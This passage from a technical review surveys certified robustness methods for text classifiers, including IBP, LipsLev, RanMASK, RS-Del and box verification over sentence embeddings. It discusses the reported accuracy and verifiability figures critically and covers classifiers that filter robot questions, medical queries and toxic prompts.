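Clean accuracy fell from 89% to 81% for the convolutional network on IMDB and from 83% to 79% for the simpler network on SNLI. The IMDB network scored only 86% on its own training reviews, and making it deeper or wider didn't help, which is evidence against a simple lack of capacity. Jia and colleagues think tighter limits or better optimisation might recover some of the lost accuracy.

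Verifiable training took two to four times as long per epoch as normal training. At test time, computing the proofs for 1,000 reviews took five seconds, while GeneticAttack took over three hours.

#### Narrower boxes through training

Jia and colleagues add a layer that transforms each pretrained word embedding before IBP computes the box, so training can move synonyms into positions that fit a narrow box. Without this setup, no convolutional network exceeded 52.2% verified accuracy on the development reviews.

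A simpler method would give all synonyms the same embedding, much as Jones and colleagues grouped words that share a typo. Jia and colleagues found that linking each word to its neighbours, and those to their own neighbours, would put 19,122 of 50,000 words in a single group, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

#### What the word list leaves out

The guarantee covers only the listed substitutes. TextFooler draws on a longer list, so it can use words that the proof never covered.

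The list can also include doubtful synonyms. In published examples of the attack, "worst" became "toughest" and "bad" became "wicked". Training on such swaps, like training on invalid attacks, may explain part of the drop in clean accuracy.

Research on certificates for word substitution continues, for example in *S-GBT* (2026), which proposes a different way to bound the effect of a swap.

### Insertions and deletions

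Interval bound propagation (IBP) needs a text of fixed length, but inserting or deleting a character changes the length and shifts everything after it. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (2025) avoids this problem with a method called LipsLev, which limits how much a single edit can change the classifier's scores.

The margin $g(x)$ is the score of the correct label minus that of another label. If one edit can change the margin by at most $G$, then $k$ edits can change it by at most $kG$. The label is therefore safe for every number of edits up to

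$$k^\star = \left\lfloor \frac{g(x)}{G} \right\rfloor$$

taking the smallest value over all the other labels. With a margin of 2.5 and $G = 1$, the proof covers two edits.

For a convolutional network, LipsLev finds $G$ by multiplying one factor per layer. The factor for the embeddings is the largest shift that an insertion, deletion or replacement can cause. The factor for a convolutional layer is the sum of the sizes of its filter weights, because each character affects several neighbouring outputs. During training, the method divides each layer's output by that layer's factor, which keeps $G$ at or below 1.

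The experiments compare all four accuracies. For each dataset, the table shows the version of the network with the highest LipsLev result for one edit. All figures are percentages.

| Dataset | Clean | Charmer, one edit | Exhaustive, one edit | Verified by IBP, one edit | Verified by LipsLev, one edit | Verified by LipsLev, two edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG's News | 74.8 | 62.2 | 62.1 | 29.1 | 38.8 | 13.9 |
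| SST-2 | 69.7 | 45.3 | 45.2 | 19.0 | 18.7 | 1.8 |
| IMDB | 74.6 | 67.4 | 67.4 | 61.5 | 31.4 | 5.9 |
| Fake-News | 98.0 | 92.0 | 92.0 | 91.3 | 91.3 | 75.3 |

The IBP results come from a version adapted to handle insertions and deletions, which runs every edited text through the first part of the network. It took slightly longer than exhaustive search and proved robustness for fewer texts. LipsLev took about 0.01 seconds per AG's News text, compared with 29 seconds for exhaustive search.

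Charmer's estimates were within 0.2 points of exhaustive accuracy in every single-edit test, whereas HotFlip's had been as much as 49 points too high. A strong attack can therefore estimate robustness well, but it cannot guarantee it. This lends some support to the 69.5% robust accuracy of the BERT model trained on Charmer, although that model could have learned to resist Charmer's search in particular. An exhaustive test would check the figure for single edits. With about 12,000 edits for each of the 872 SST-2 sentences, it would take around ten million classifications, which is feasible for a model of BERT's size.

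LipsLev fails to verify many safe texts. On AG's News, its verified accuracy for one edit is 23 points below the figure from exhaustive checking. Longer texts are easier to verify, probably because one character matters less in them. The most favourable results are for Fake-News, but they come from only 50 articles.

Limiting $G$ greatly reduces clean accuracy. On SST-2 validation sentences, the limited network scored 65.6%, compared with 86.1% for a comparable network without the limit. Adding layers lowered both clean and verified accuracy. The method also doesn't cover models such as BERT, whose tokenizers merge characters and whose attention layers have no fixed limit on how much a small change can move the output.

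A softer version of the training penalized a large $G$. With the strongest penalty, one SST-2 network reached 55.7% verified accuracy, compared with 7.3% for its counterpart with a fixed limit. But the network had become almost constant. Its clean accuracy was only 56.2%, and always giving the same label would score 55.7%.

### Randomised smoothing

Large language models are too deep for interval bound propagation (IBP) to give useful bounds. Randomised smoothing avoids this problem by proving robustness for a vote over the classifier's predictions on many randomly altered copies of the text, and it needs only the classifier's outputs. Ye, Gong and Liu (2020) applied it to BERT in *SAFER* by replacing words with random synonyms, which requires knowing the attacker's synonym list.

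Zeng, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, remove that requirement. Their method, RanMASK, hides a fixed share of the words at random, classifies the result, repeats this many times and returns the most common label. They also train the classifier on masked text. It doesn't matter whether the attacker swaps a word or misspells it, because the mask hides it either way.

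Suppose a text has $h$ words, of which $k$ stay visible in each copy, and an attacker changes $d$ words. The share of copies in which at least one changed word is visible is

$$\Delta = 1 - \binom{h-d}{k} \Big/ \binom{h}{k}$$

All other copies are identical for the original and the altered text, so they produce the same votes. If $p(x)$ is the share of votes for the correct label, then

$$p(x') \ge p(x) - \beta\Delta$$

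where $\beta$ is the share of correct votes among the copies of the original in which at least one of those $d$ positions is visible. The label is safe if the right-hand side is above one half.

With 90% of the words masked, a 40-word news item has four visible words. If an attacker changes three words, at least one of them appears in 27.7% of the masked copies. Even if the classifier mislabeled all of those copies, the correct label would still win if it had over 77.7% of the votes on the original.

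Heavier masking allows stronger guarantees but removes information. Zeng and colleagues report the following results for RoBERTa, where the "median" is the largest number of changed words for which they claim to certify more than half of the test texts.

| Words masked (%) | Clean accuracy, AG's News (%) | Median, AG's News | Clean accuracy, SST-2 (%) | Median, SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 96.2 | 1 | 91.2 | 1 |
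| 60 | 95.7 | 2 | 84.3 | 1 |
| 70 | 94.5 | 2 | 83.3 | 2 |
| 80 | 92.0 | 3 | 81.4 | 2 |
| 90 | 91.1 | 5 | 49.6 | none |

A classifier can still identify the topic of a news article under heavy masking because many of the words point to the same topic. The sentiment of a short review may depend on one or two words, and with 90% of the words masked, the classifier does no better than guessing.

#### Doubts about the certificates

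The reported medians are probably one word too high. When 40% of the words are masked, a changed word is visible in about 60% of the copies. Zeng and colleagues set $\beta$ equal to $p(x)$, so the guaranteed share of votes is at most about 40%. That is too low to certify even one changed word, but they report a median of one.

Their published pseudocode suggests why. It starts at zero changed words and adds one each time the test succeeds, so the total it returns is one more than the last number that passed. If their software does the same, the best medians are actually four words on AG's News and one on SST-2. *MaskPure* (2024) follows a similar procedure, and its reported median of one word with only 10% of the words masked has the same problem.

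$\beta$ is also an estimate. Zeng and colleagues found that it was close to $p(x)$ when the changed positions were random. But an attacker would target the most informative words, and copies that show those words are probably more likely to get the correct label, which would make $\beta$ larger. Setting $\beta$ to 1 is always safe but gives weaker guarantees. Even then, the certificate holds with 95% confidence, because it is based on a sample of 5,000 masked copies.

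#### RanMASK under attack

RanMASK with 90% masking also did well against actual attacks on AG's News. Robust accuracy rose from 15.8% to 55.1% under TextFooler and from 33.0% to 57.5% under the character attack DeepWordBug. Clean accuracy fell by about three to four points. Adversarial training rarely gave this much protection against both kinds of attack.

As with TTSO++, part of that protection may come from hiding the score changes that guide a greedy search, because a majority vote often stays the same when the scores change. When Zeng and colleagues averaged the scores instead of counting votes, robust accuracy under TextFooler was 42.7%. The difference between voting and averaging was much larger for a BERT version that masked only 5% of the words, which had 68.6% robust accuracy with votes and 13.2% with averaged scores.

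Two later papers add to these doubts. *Randomized Smoothing with Masked Inference for Adversarially Robust Text Classifications* (2023) found that a model with random masking became easier to attack as it used more masked copies, and concluded that its robustness came largely from obscuring the attack. *Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations* (2023) found that RanMASK lost more clean accuracy than other defences. RanMASK's robust accuracy on AG's News was only 19.8% against the rephrasing attack MAYA.

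A correct certificate holds no matter how the attacker searches, so neither finding invalidates the mathematics of smoothing. *RobustMask* (2025) has since extended random masking to models that rank search results.

#### Random deletion

RanMASK's certificate assumes the number of words stays the same, so it doesn't cover Charmer's trick of splitting a word with a space. *RS-Del* (2023) handles changes in length by deleting parts of the input at random instead of masking them, and *CERT-ED* (2024) derives a similar certificate for text classification.

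If RS-Del deletes each character with probability $q$, and the correct label wins a share $\mu$ of the votes on the original, then after $r$ edits its share is at least

$$\mu - 1 + q^r$$

With $q = 0.9$ and $\mu = 0.95$, the correct label keeps at least 54% of the votes after five edits. After six, its share could fall to 48%, so the guarantee covers at most five edits.

*Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* tested RS-Del with 90% deletion on its own convolutional networks. On SST-2, RS-Del verified 21.1% of sentences for one edit, compared with 18.7% for LipsLev, but clean accuracy fell from 69.7% to 56.4%. On AG's News, RS-Del verified only 4.6%, compared with 38.8% for LipsLev, and clean accuracy fell from 74.8% to 48.2%. The networks were trained on full texts but had to classify texts with 90% of the characters deleted. Training them on shortened texts, as RanMASK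 trains on masked texts, would probably have improved both verified and clean accuracy.

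## Formal verification of classifiers on sentence embeddings

Interval bound propagation (IBP) proves little about networks as deep as BERT. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, avoid this problem by splitting the classifier in two. A large pretrained encoder turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and a small network assigns the label from that list. They train and verify only the small network.

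The classifier would act as a filter in front of a chatbot. In one task, it has to recognise questions about whether the user is talking to a machine, because proposed laws would require a chatbot to answer these truthfully. The dataset for this task, R-U-A-Robot, has 3,400 such questions (680 of them ambiguous) and 3,400 other sentences. In the other task, it has to recognise medical questions so that the chatbot doesn't give medical advice. The dataset for that task has 1,417 medical queries and 1,500 others.

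### From a sentence to a box

The method has five steps:

1. Make several randomly altered versions of a sentence.
2. Compute the embeddings of the original and the altered versions.
3. Draw the smallest box that contains all these embeddings.
4. Train the classifier on the worst points that a gradient search finds in the box.
5. Run a verifier, which tries to prove that the classifier gives the right label everywhere in the box.

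The character changes insert, delete, repeat or swap a letter, or replace it with one from a neighbouring key. "Are you a robot?" might become "Are you a ronot?" They never affect the first or last letter of a word, or words with fewer than three letters. The word changes delete or repeat a word, reorder words, add a negation, or change the tense or number of a verb. They do not include synonyms, which Casadio and colleagues leave to models that rephrase whole sentences. Each sentence gets five character variants in one set of experiments and six word variants in another.

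The encoder is Sentence-BERT, a relative of BERT that is trained to give sentences of similar meaning similar embeddings. The version used here has 22 million parameters and produces an embedding of 384 numbers for each sentence. The classifier takes 30 inputs, and the paper does not appear to explain how the 384 numbers are reduced to 30. The classifier has one hidden layer of 128 neurons and two outputs, which gives it about 4,200 parameters, compared with 110 million for BERT.

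As in IBP, the box runs in each dimension $j$ from a lowest value $\ell_j$ to a highest value $u_j$, here taken over the embeddings of the sentence and its variants. Before drawing the boxes, Casadio and colleagues rotate the data so that the directions in which the sentences vary most line up with the axes, which can remove a lot of empty space. For example, the smallest upright box around the points (0, 0), (2, 2) and (1.1, 0.9) has an area of 4. The points lie close to a diagonal line, so after a 45-degree rotation the smallest upright box has an area of only 0.4.

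Even a rotated box is mostly empty, because it extends in all 30 dimensions, while a sentence and its six word variants give seven points that lie in a flat region of at most six dimensions. The convex hull, the smallest convex region that contains the points, would be tighter. Casadio and colleagues rule it out because, in 30 dimensions, the computation needed to construct it grows roughly as the number of points to the power of 15.

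These boxes also differ from those of Jia and colleagues, which contain the embedding of every substitute on a list. A box around five random typos is only certain to contain those five, so the proof may not cover another typo in the same sentence. Verifiability therefore differs from verified accuracy, which covers every change the attacker may make.

### Training inside the boxes

For training, Casadio and colleagues adapt the gradient search of Mądry and colleagues. Starting from a point in the box, each step moves in the direction that raises the loss and then returns to the box if it has left it:

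$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_{[\ell,u]}\Big(x_t + \gamma \odot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x_t, y)\big)\Big)$$

The projection $\Pi_{[\ell,u]}$ sets any coordinate outside its limits to the nearer limit. The step size $\gamma$ has a separate value for each dimension because a box can be much wider in one direction than in another. The classifier then learns to correctly label the point where the search ends. As with other training on perturbed embeddings, this point probably doesn't correspond to an actual sentence.

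They compare this with data augmentation, which covers only the points that define a box, whereas the gradient search also covers the space between them.

### Results for questions about robots

Verifiability is the share of boxes in which the verifier proves that every point gets the right label. The figures below come from the verifier Marabou, and the ± values are standard deviations over five runs. The cubes in the last row have sides of length 0.1 and are centred on the original sentences, so they are built without information about how people misspell or rephrase.

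| Training | Test accuracy (%) | Verifiability, word boxes (%) | Verifiability, character boxes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.57 ± 0.18 | 11.69 | 4.88 |
| Augmentation, characters | 93.20 ± 0.35 | 13.90 | 8.49 |
| Augmentation, words | 94.59 ± 0.36 | 11.30 | 3.87 |
| Adversarial, character boxes | 92.51 ± 0.38 | 41.93 | 30.41 |
| Adversarial, word boxes | 92.37 ± 0.29 | 45.12 | 25.82 |
| Adversarial, cubes | 92.24 ± 0.19 | 41.93 | 21.99 |

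Adversarial training in the boxes lowered accuracy by about one point and greatly raised verifiability. Training on word changes and training on character changes reduced accuracy almost equally, by 1.2 and 1.1 points. In the 2024 comparison of Charmer and TextGrad, the gap between word and character training was over six points. The word and character boxes have nearly the same average volume, so the similar losses here fit the idea that accuracy loss depends on the size of the region the model has to handle more than on whether the changes affect words or characters. The evidence is weak because these word changes are random and include no synonyms, and the encoder stays fixed.

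Training on either kind of box also greatly improved verifiability on the other. Training on character boxes raised verifiability on word boxes from 11.7% to 41.9%, close to the 45.1% from training on word boxes. BERT showed no such transfer between Charmer and TextFooler. One likely reason for the transfer between boxes is that a sentence's word and character boxes both contain the original sentence and are similar in size, so they may overlap heavily. Casadio and colleagues did not measure the overlap.

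Augmentation improved verifiability much less. The network with word augmentation had the best test accuracy and classified 98.6% of its training sentences correctly, yet Marabou verified only 11.3% of the word boxes. A classifier can be right about nearly every sentence used to draw the boxes and still misclassify other points inside them.

### Results for medical questions

On the medical data, Casadio and colleagues replaced the word boxes with boxes around sentences from Polyjuice, a version of GPT-2 that generates variations of a sentence. They left out negation because it could change the correct label, as when "pain when straightening knee" becomes "no pain when straightening knee". They also left out changes to verb tense or number, which human annotators would find difficult and which are impossible in queries without a verb.

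| Training | Test accuracy (%) | Verifiability, character boxes (%) | Verifiability, Polyjuice boxes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.49 ± 0.26 | 64.03 | 61.57 |
| Augmentation, characters | 93.46 ± 0.30 | 37.05 | 49.65 |
| Augmentation, Polyjuice | 93.19 ± 0.39 | 39.00 | 38.22 |
| Adversarial, character boxes | 95.09 ± 0.16 | 77.59 | 76.58 |
| Adversarial, Polyjuice boxes | 93.49 ± 0.32 | 81.94 | 82.24 |
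| Adversarial, cubes | 95.04 ± 0.24 | 79.32 | 66.22 |

Here, training in character boxes raised accuracy and verifiability, much as mild attacks raised accuracy in the A2T and HotFlip experiments. Training in the Polyjuice boxes gave the highest verifiability but lowered accuracy by a point. The Polyjuice boxes have over 200 times the volume of the character boxes, but because they have 30 dimensions, their sides are only about a fifth longer on average.

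Even the standard network is far more verifiable on this task than on the robot questions, probably because the two classes are further apart. A question about painkillers has little in common with most other queries, while "Are you a robot?" differs from "Are you a liar?" by one word. Some of the robot labels also look doubtful. For example, the scrambled sentence "are robot you you a" counts as negative, although reordering the words in a positive question could produce something very similar.

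### How much comes from the changes themselves

Casadio and colleagues conclude that knowledge of realistic changes matters most in making training effective. Their cubes are a good test of this because they have about the same volume as the word and character boxes.

For the robot questions, training in cubes improved verifiability on word boxes by about 90% as much as training in word boxes did, and on character boxes by about two thirds as much as training in character boxes did. On the medical data, training in cubes gave higher verifiability on character boxes than training in character boxes did (79.3% against 77.6%), with nearly the same accuracy. Much of the benefit therefore comes from training on a region of the right size. Realistic changes helped most with the Polyjuice boxes, where training in cubes reached only 66.2% verifiability. The paper gives no spread for verifiability,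 so small differences may be due to chance.

There is better evidence that shape matters at the verification stage. Marabou proved the standard network correct in only 1.8% of the cubes around robot questions but in 11.7% of the word boxes, even though the word boxes have slightly more volume. Size also matters a great deal. A different verifier, ERAN, proved the same network correct in none of the cubes with sides of 0.1 but in 88.7% of those with sides of 0.01. However, cubes that small contain almost no sentences other than the original.

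### Complete and incomplete verifiers

A verifier may report that a box is safe, that it contains a point the network misclassifies, or that the result is inconclusive. A complete verifier always reaches one of the first two results given enough time. An incomplete verifier can fail to reach either, however long it runs, because it uses approximate bounds on the network's output.

Suppose a network has one input $x$ between −1 and 1, and labels it positive when this score is above zero:

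$$1.5 - \max(0, x) - \max(0, -x)$$

The lowest score is 0.5, at either end of the range, so every input in the range is classified as positive. Simple interval bounds allow both maxima to reach 1 at once, which gives a lower bound of −0.5, so the proof fails. If the verifier splits the range at zero, one maximum is always 0 in each half. The lower bound is then 0.5 in both halves, which completes the proof.

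Complete verifiers for ReLU networks split the problem into cases by which side of zero each neuron's input falls on, since a ReLU is linear on either side. Once the verifier has fixed the side for every neuron, the whole network is linear and standard methods find its lowest score exactly. With 128 neurons there could be $2^{128}$ cases, but rough bounds usually rule out most of them before any split. This method, called branch and bound, is practical for a classifier of this size.

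Casadio and colleagues ran four verifiers on the medical classifier they had trained using Polyjuice boxes. One of the verifiers, CORA, accepts zonotopes as well as boxes. A zonotope is a shape built by adding up line segments, and it can fit the points more closely than a box.

| Verifier | Shape | Verifiability (%) |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | Box | 88.41 |
| Marabou | Box | 82.24 |
| ERAN | Box | 57.36 |
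| CORA | Zonotope | 55.73 |
| CORA | Box | 29.10 |

Marabou and α,β-CROWN are complete verifiers because they can split cases, while ERAN and CORA are incomplete and may fail to verify a box that is safe. All four box results use the same network and boxes, so the true share of safe boxes is the same in each. If the proofs are sound, at least 88.4% of the boxes are safe, and CORA failed to verify about two thirds of the safe boxes. The 6-point gap between Marabou and α,β-CROWN probably comes from time limits or settings, because two complete verifiers would agree if both ran to completion. One passage in the paper reports higher verifiability for Marabou than for α,β-CROWN, but the published comparison shows the opposite.

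The choice of verifier can also change which training method looks best. On the medical Polyjuice boxes, the two verifiers used throughout the study gave these results:

| Training | Verifiability with ERAN (%) | Verifiability with Marabou (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 50.09 | 61.57 |
| Augmentation, characters | 26.97 | 49.65 |
| Adversarial, character boxes | 55.44 | 76.58 |
| Adversarial, Polyjuice boxes | 57.36 | 82.24 |
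| Adversarial, cubes | 59.76 | 66.22 |

Training in cubes scores 2 points higher than training in Polyjuice boxes when the verifier is ERAN, but 16 points lower when it is Marabou. The effect of augmentation also depends on the verifier. Casadio and colleagues say that augmentation reduces verifiability. On character boxes for the robot questions, ERAN's figure did fall from 0.87% to zero after character augmentation, but Marabou's rose from 4.88% to 8.49%.

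The result from an incomplete verifier depends on both whether a box is safe and whether the network is easy to bound. Training can change either, so comparisons between training methods are more reliable with a complete verifier, provided that it rarely runs out of time.

### Proofs for one class only

Casadio and colleagues draw boxes only around positive sentences (robot questions or medical queries). They reason that missing such a question is worse than flagging a harmless one, and that the negative class has no common meaning to enclose. But a classifier that labels everything positive would have 100% verifiability, and training in positive boxes pushes a classifier toward labeling more inputs positive.

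A second set of experiments used larger collections of variants, including rephrasings by Vicuna, a chat model from 2023. Precision is the share of flagged questions that are truly positive, and recall is the share of positive questions that the classifier flags. A footnote in the paper swaps the two definitions, but the figures fit the usual ones. The accuracies are calculated from precision and recall, assuming that half the test questions are positive, as in the full dataset.

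| Encoder | Training | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence-BERT, 22 million parameters | Standard | 95.7 | 91.3 | 93.6 |
| Sentence-BERT, 22 million parameters | Adversarial | 85.0 | 98.6 | 90.6 |
| SGPT, 2.7 billion parameters | Standard | 96.7 | 87.3 | 92.2 |
| SGPT, 2.7 billion parameters | Adversarial | 60.2 | 99.8 | 66.9 |

With the larger encoder, the trained classifier caught almost every robot question but also flagged about two thirds of the other sentences. Marabou still verified only about 12% of the boxes. The boxes had far greater volume in this encoder's embedding space, so training forced a positive label on much more of the space. The one-point loss in the first experiments therefore doesn't carry over to other encoders and variants.

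Results on the medical data were better. With Sentence-BERT, recall rose from 93.3% to 97.4% and precision fell only from 95.2% to 93.4%.

Casadio and colleagues then removed variants whose embeddings had a cosine similarity of 0.6 or less to the original. With Sentence-BERT, this raised verifiability from 15.9% to 21.9% on the robot questions and from 70.6% to 73.5% on the medical ones. Part of the gain is probably automatic, because a box around fewer variants is smaller and easier to verify.

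### Random changes and familiar sentences

The proofs provide little evidence of robustness to deliberate attacks. Each box contains a handful of randomly chosen edits, whereas Charmer picks the most damaging of thousands. The typos also leave the first and last letters unchanged, and earlier defences looked strong under this same rule until Charmer ignored it. Casadio and colleagues did not attack the classifiers with TextFooler, Charmer or any similar search, so it is unknown whether higher verifiability made them harder to fool.

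The boxes also surround sentences from the training data, and in several table rows the network was trained within the same boxes that the verifier then checked. High verifiability in those rows could partly reflect the network memorising these regions. Drawing boxes around held-out sentences would be a stricter test. The paper lists 3,400 boxes for the robot questions, equal to the number of positive sentences in the whole dataset, but its total volumes are consistent with 2,890 boxes, or 85% of that number.

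Random changes seem to keep the correct label more often than many word attacks do. Two annotators compared 290 altered sentences with their originals. They judged the label still correct for 85% to 98% of the character and word changes, depending on the annotator and dataset, and for 70% to 88% of Vicuna's rephrasings. These figures are rough because the annotators often disagreed about which sentences had changed label.

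Finally, the proof does not cover the encoder. A single typo can move a sentence's embedding out of its box, and the method does not limit how far. A proof for the whole system would have to include the encoder, but according to Casadio and colleagues, even α,β-CROWN could handle only networks with tens of millions of parameters in 2024, too few for BERT.

### Work from 2025 and 2026

Researchers have continued to avoid verifying large encoders. *Language Models That Walk the Talk* (2025) seeks formal proofs of fairness and of toxicity detection under word substitutions, but excludes BERT and larger models because verifying them is intractable. *Statistical Runtime Verification for LLMs via Robustness Estimation* (2025) estimates robustness from a model's scores on many altered inputs instead of proving it exactly.

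Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (*Beyond Red-Teaming*, 2026) apply rotated boxes to much larger classifiers that detect harmful prompts. They trained BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B for this task, including the encoder, but verified only the final layer. That layer computes a weighted sum and converts it to a score between 0 and 1. With only one layer, the IBP rule for a linear layer gives the exact lowest sum in a box. If the score for that sum is above the classifier's threshold, the whole box is safe.

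Kezins and colleagues drew either one box around 10,000 toxic prompts or several boxes around clusters of them, and no configuration passed verification. They found that the classifiers gave some of those prompts scores between 0.002 and 0.070, well below every threshold. A box that contains a misclassified prompt can't be safe, so the failed proofs partly reflect errors that an ordinary test would find.

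They also fitted bell-shaped distributions to the embeddings of the toxic prompts and calculated the share of each distribution above two thresholds. One threshold best separated harmful from harmless prompts, and the other was lower and caught all 100 harmful prompts in the test set. The two thresholds are the same for Llama.

| Classifier | Threshold | Accuracy on 200 prompts (%) | Share of the distribution above the threshold (%) |
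|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.48 | 90.0 | 55 |
| BERT | 0.13 | 70.5 | 100 |
| GPT-2 | 0.37 | 80.0 | 90 |
| GPT-2 | 0.15 | 58.5 | 98 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.80 | 98.5 | 80 |

Lowering BERT's threshold raised the share from 55% to 100% but cut accuracy by almost 20 points, because the classifier then flagged many harmless prompts. The 100% applies to the fitted distribution, not to the prompts themselves, some of which scored below 0.13.

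These boxes don't involve word or character changes, so the experiment doesn't test the 2024 results on the two kinds of training. A brief search found no later study that repeats that comparison, though one may exist. Casadio and colleagues contributed a text benchmark to the 2024 edition of an annual competition for verifiers, apparently the one that *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) lists as Safenlp. Safenlp also appears in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), where verifiers proved some of its boxes safe and found errors in others, and in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026).

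## Combining accuracy, attack results and verification

A useless classifier can score perfectly on a single measure. For example, a program that labels every sentence "positive" has an attack success rate of zero, and a verifier would prove it correct in every box around a positive sentence. A more sensible network may be provably correct only in boxes so small that real messages almost never fall in them. Casadio and colleagues propose two further metrics for verified classifiers, generalisability and embedding error, to measure what the boxes contain.

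### Generalisability

Generalisability is the share of newly generated sentences of like meaning whose embeddings fall inside the given boxes. If $V$ is the set of embeddings of the new sentences and $S_1,\dots,S_l$ are the boxes, it equals

$$\mathcal{G} = \frac{\big|V \cap (S_1 \cup \dots \cup S_l)\big|}{|V|}$$

The formula involves neither the classifier nor the verifier, so generalisability can be high even if no box passes verification.

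For the robot questions, Casadio and colleagues generated 144,500 new sentences with eleven kinds of random character and word changes. The table compares four ways of drawing regions around the original questions. ERAN is an incomplete verifier and Marabou is a complete one.

| Region | Average volume | Verifiability, standard network, ERAN (%) | Verifiability, network trained in word boxes, Marabou (%) | Generalisability (%) |
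|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cubes of half-width 0.005 | $10^{-60}$ | 88.67 | not published | 1.95 |
| Cubes of half-width 0.05 | $10^{-30}$ | 0.00 | 12.17 | 38.47 |
| Word boxes | $1.3 \times 10^{-30}$ | 1.80 | 45.12 | 47.67 |
| One box for the whole class | $7.6 \times 10^{-11}$ | 0.00 | not published | 50.91 |

The proofs for the smallest cubes are valid but cover little beyond the original sentences. These cubes were verified almost twice as often as the word boxes (88.67% compared with 45.12%), but they contain only 2,821 of the new sentences, fewer than one per cube. On the medical data, ERAN verified 97.86% of such cubes, but all 989 of them together contained only 10 of 11,209 new sentences.

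Comparing 88.67% with 45.12% also understates how hard the larger regions are to verify, because adversarial training and a stronger verifier helped produce the second figure. With the standard network, ERAN verifies only 1.80% of the word boxes.

How many new sentences a region contains depends on its shape as well as its size. The word boxes contain 9 percentage points more of the new sentences than cubes of about the same volume. The single box around the whole class, which Casadio and colleagues shrank to leave out negative sentences, has over $10^{19}$ times the volume of a word box but contains only 3 points more than the word boxes do.

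The entries for Safenlp in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* list a result for each box and the verifiers' running times. Neither shows how many sentences a box holds.

### New sentences inside verified boxes

For the robot questions, the published figures only establish that the share of new sentences with a guaranteed label is between 0 and 47.67%. Verification succeeds for 45.12% of the boxes, and generalisability is 47.67%, but generalisability counts the new sentences in all the boxes, including those that failed verification. Those sentences could all be in boxes that failed, so that none has a guarantee, or all in boxes that passed. Multiplying the two percentages gives 21.5%, which would be the correct share if the verified boxes held a proportional share of the new sentences. They probably hold less, since smaller boxes are easier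 to verify.

The new sentences were also easy, because six of the eleven kinds of change are the word changes that Casadio and colleagues used to draw the word boxes. Some of these changes have few possible results. For example, "Are you a robot?" allows only four one-word deletions, so some of the new sentences may be exact copies of sentences that were used to draw the box. Casadio and colleagues don't mention checking for duplicates.

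In their later experiment with Vicuna's rephrasings, they counted only the variants inside verified boxes. The adversarially trained networks below use boxes drawn after a similarity filter removed some variants. All the classifiers use Sentence-BERT embeddings, and all figures are percentages.

| Dataset | Training | Precision | Recall | Recall on altered test sentences | Verifiability | Variants inside verified boxes |
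|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot questions | Standard | 95.7 | 91.3 | 71.9 | 2.6 | 2.9 |
| Robot questions | Adversarial | 85.1 | 98.9 | 94.1 | 21.9 | 21.7 |
| Medical queries | Standard | 95.2 | 93.3 | 89.6 | 58.7 | 58.8 |
| Medical queries | Adversarial | 93.1 | 97.2 | 94.9 | 73.5 | 70.6 |

Recall on altered test sentences is the closest measure here to an attack result. Random changes made the standard network miss many more robot questions but lowered the trained network's recall by only about 5 points.

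The last column probably doesn't measure new sentences, so it may not help with the question that the product left open. The robot figures are shares of 44,013 variants, exactly the number of character, word and Vicuna variants of the positive training sentences that Casadio and colleagues list elsewhere. The medical total also matches. If these variants defined the boxes, each one lies inside its own box unless the filter removed it. The share inside verified boxes then has to be close to verifiability, as it is in all four rows.

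### Testing regions on held-out sentences

In a stricter test, Kezins and colleagues (2026) drew regions around the embeddings of 9,900 toxic prompts and checked how many of 100 other toxic prompts fell inside. A single box contained 83% of those 100 prompts for GPT-2 but only 23% for Llama-3.1-8B. These figures measure only coverage, because none of the boxes passed verification.

They attribute the low figure for Llama to how widely its embeddings of toxic prompts are scattered. The number of dimensions could explain much of it. In one dimension, a new point falls outside the range of $n$ earlier points from the same distribution with probability $2/(n+1)$, because it must be the smallest or the largest of all $n+1$. If the $d$ dimensions are independent, the chance that it falls inside the box is

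$$\Big(1 - \frac{2}{n+1}\Big)^d$$

With $n = 9{,}900$, this gives 86% for the 768 dimensions of the smallest GPT-2 and 44% for Llama's 4,096. So a box in many dimensions can exclude most new sentences even when they resemble the old ones.

Kezins and colleagues also checked how well the regions exclude harmless prompts. Precision was 89% for the Llama box and 56% for the GPT-2 box, so the GPT-2 box had better coverage partly because it included many prompts it should have excluded.

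### Embedding error

Casadio and colleagues measure the same problem with embedding error, the share of boxes that contain at least one sentence from the wrong class. If $V^-$ is the set of embeddings of sentences from the other class,

$$\mathcal{F} = \frac{1}{l}\sum_{i=1}^{l} \mathbf{1}\big[V^- \cap S_i \neq \emptyset\big]$$

where the bracket counts as 1 if the box contains such a sentence and 0 otherwise. Such a sentence in a verified box is worse than an ordinary risk of error, because the proof guarantees that the classifier will mislabel it.

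They tested the robot boxes with 40,270 variants of negative sentences. For the adversarially trained network in the table above, 101 variants fell inside verified boxes, and 3 boxes contained at least one. The paper reports this as 3 out of 3,400, or 0.09%. But the count evidently covers only verified boxes, because it changes with the network even when the boxes stay the same. About 744 boxes passed verification, so the rate among those is 0.4%. The medical boxes contained none of the 12,709 negative variants.

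Both rates are low, but the test is lenient. It used random negative variants, with no search for negative sentences that fall inside a box. It also doesn't count as errors the rephrasings that changed a positive question's class. For example, Vicuna turned "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" into "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which no longer asks whether the user is talking to a machine. As a variant of a positive sentence, it would count towards generalisability instead of embedding error.

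### Human ratings of the variants

The two annotators' judgements of the 290 variants show how often this happens. The table shows whether they judged the positive label to be correct, with percentages for correct, incorrect and unsure, in that order.

| Variants | First annotator | Second annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Robot questions, character and word changes | 88 / 1 / 11 | 85 / 5 / 10 |
| Robot questions, Vicuna | 78 / 20 / 2 | 70 / 24 / 6 |
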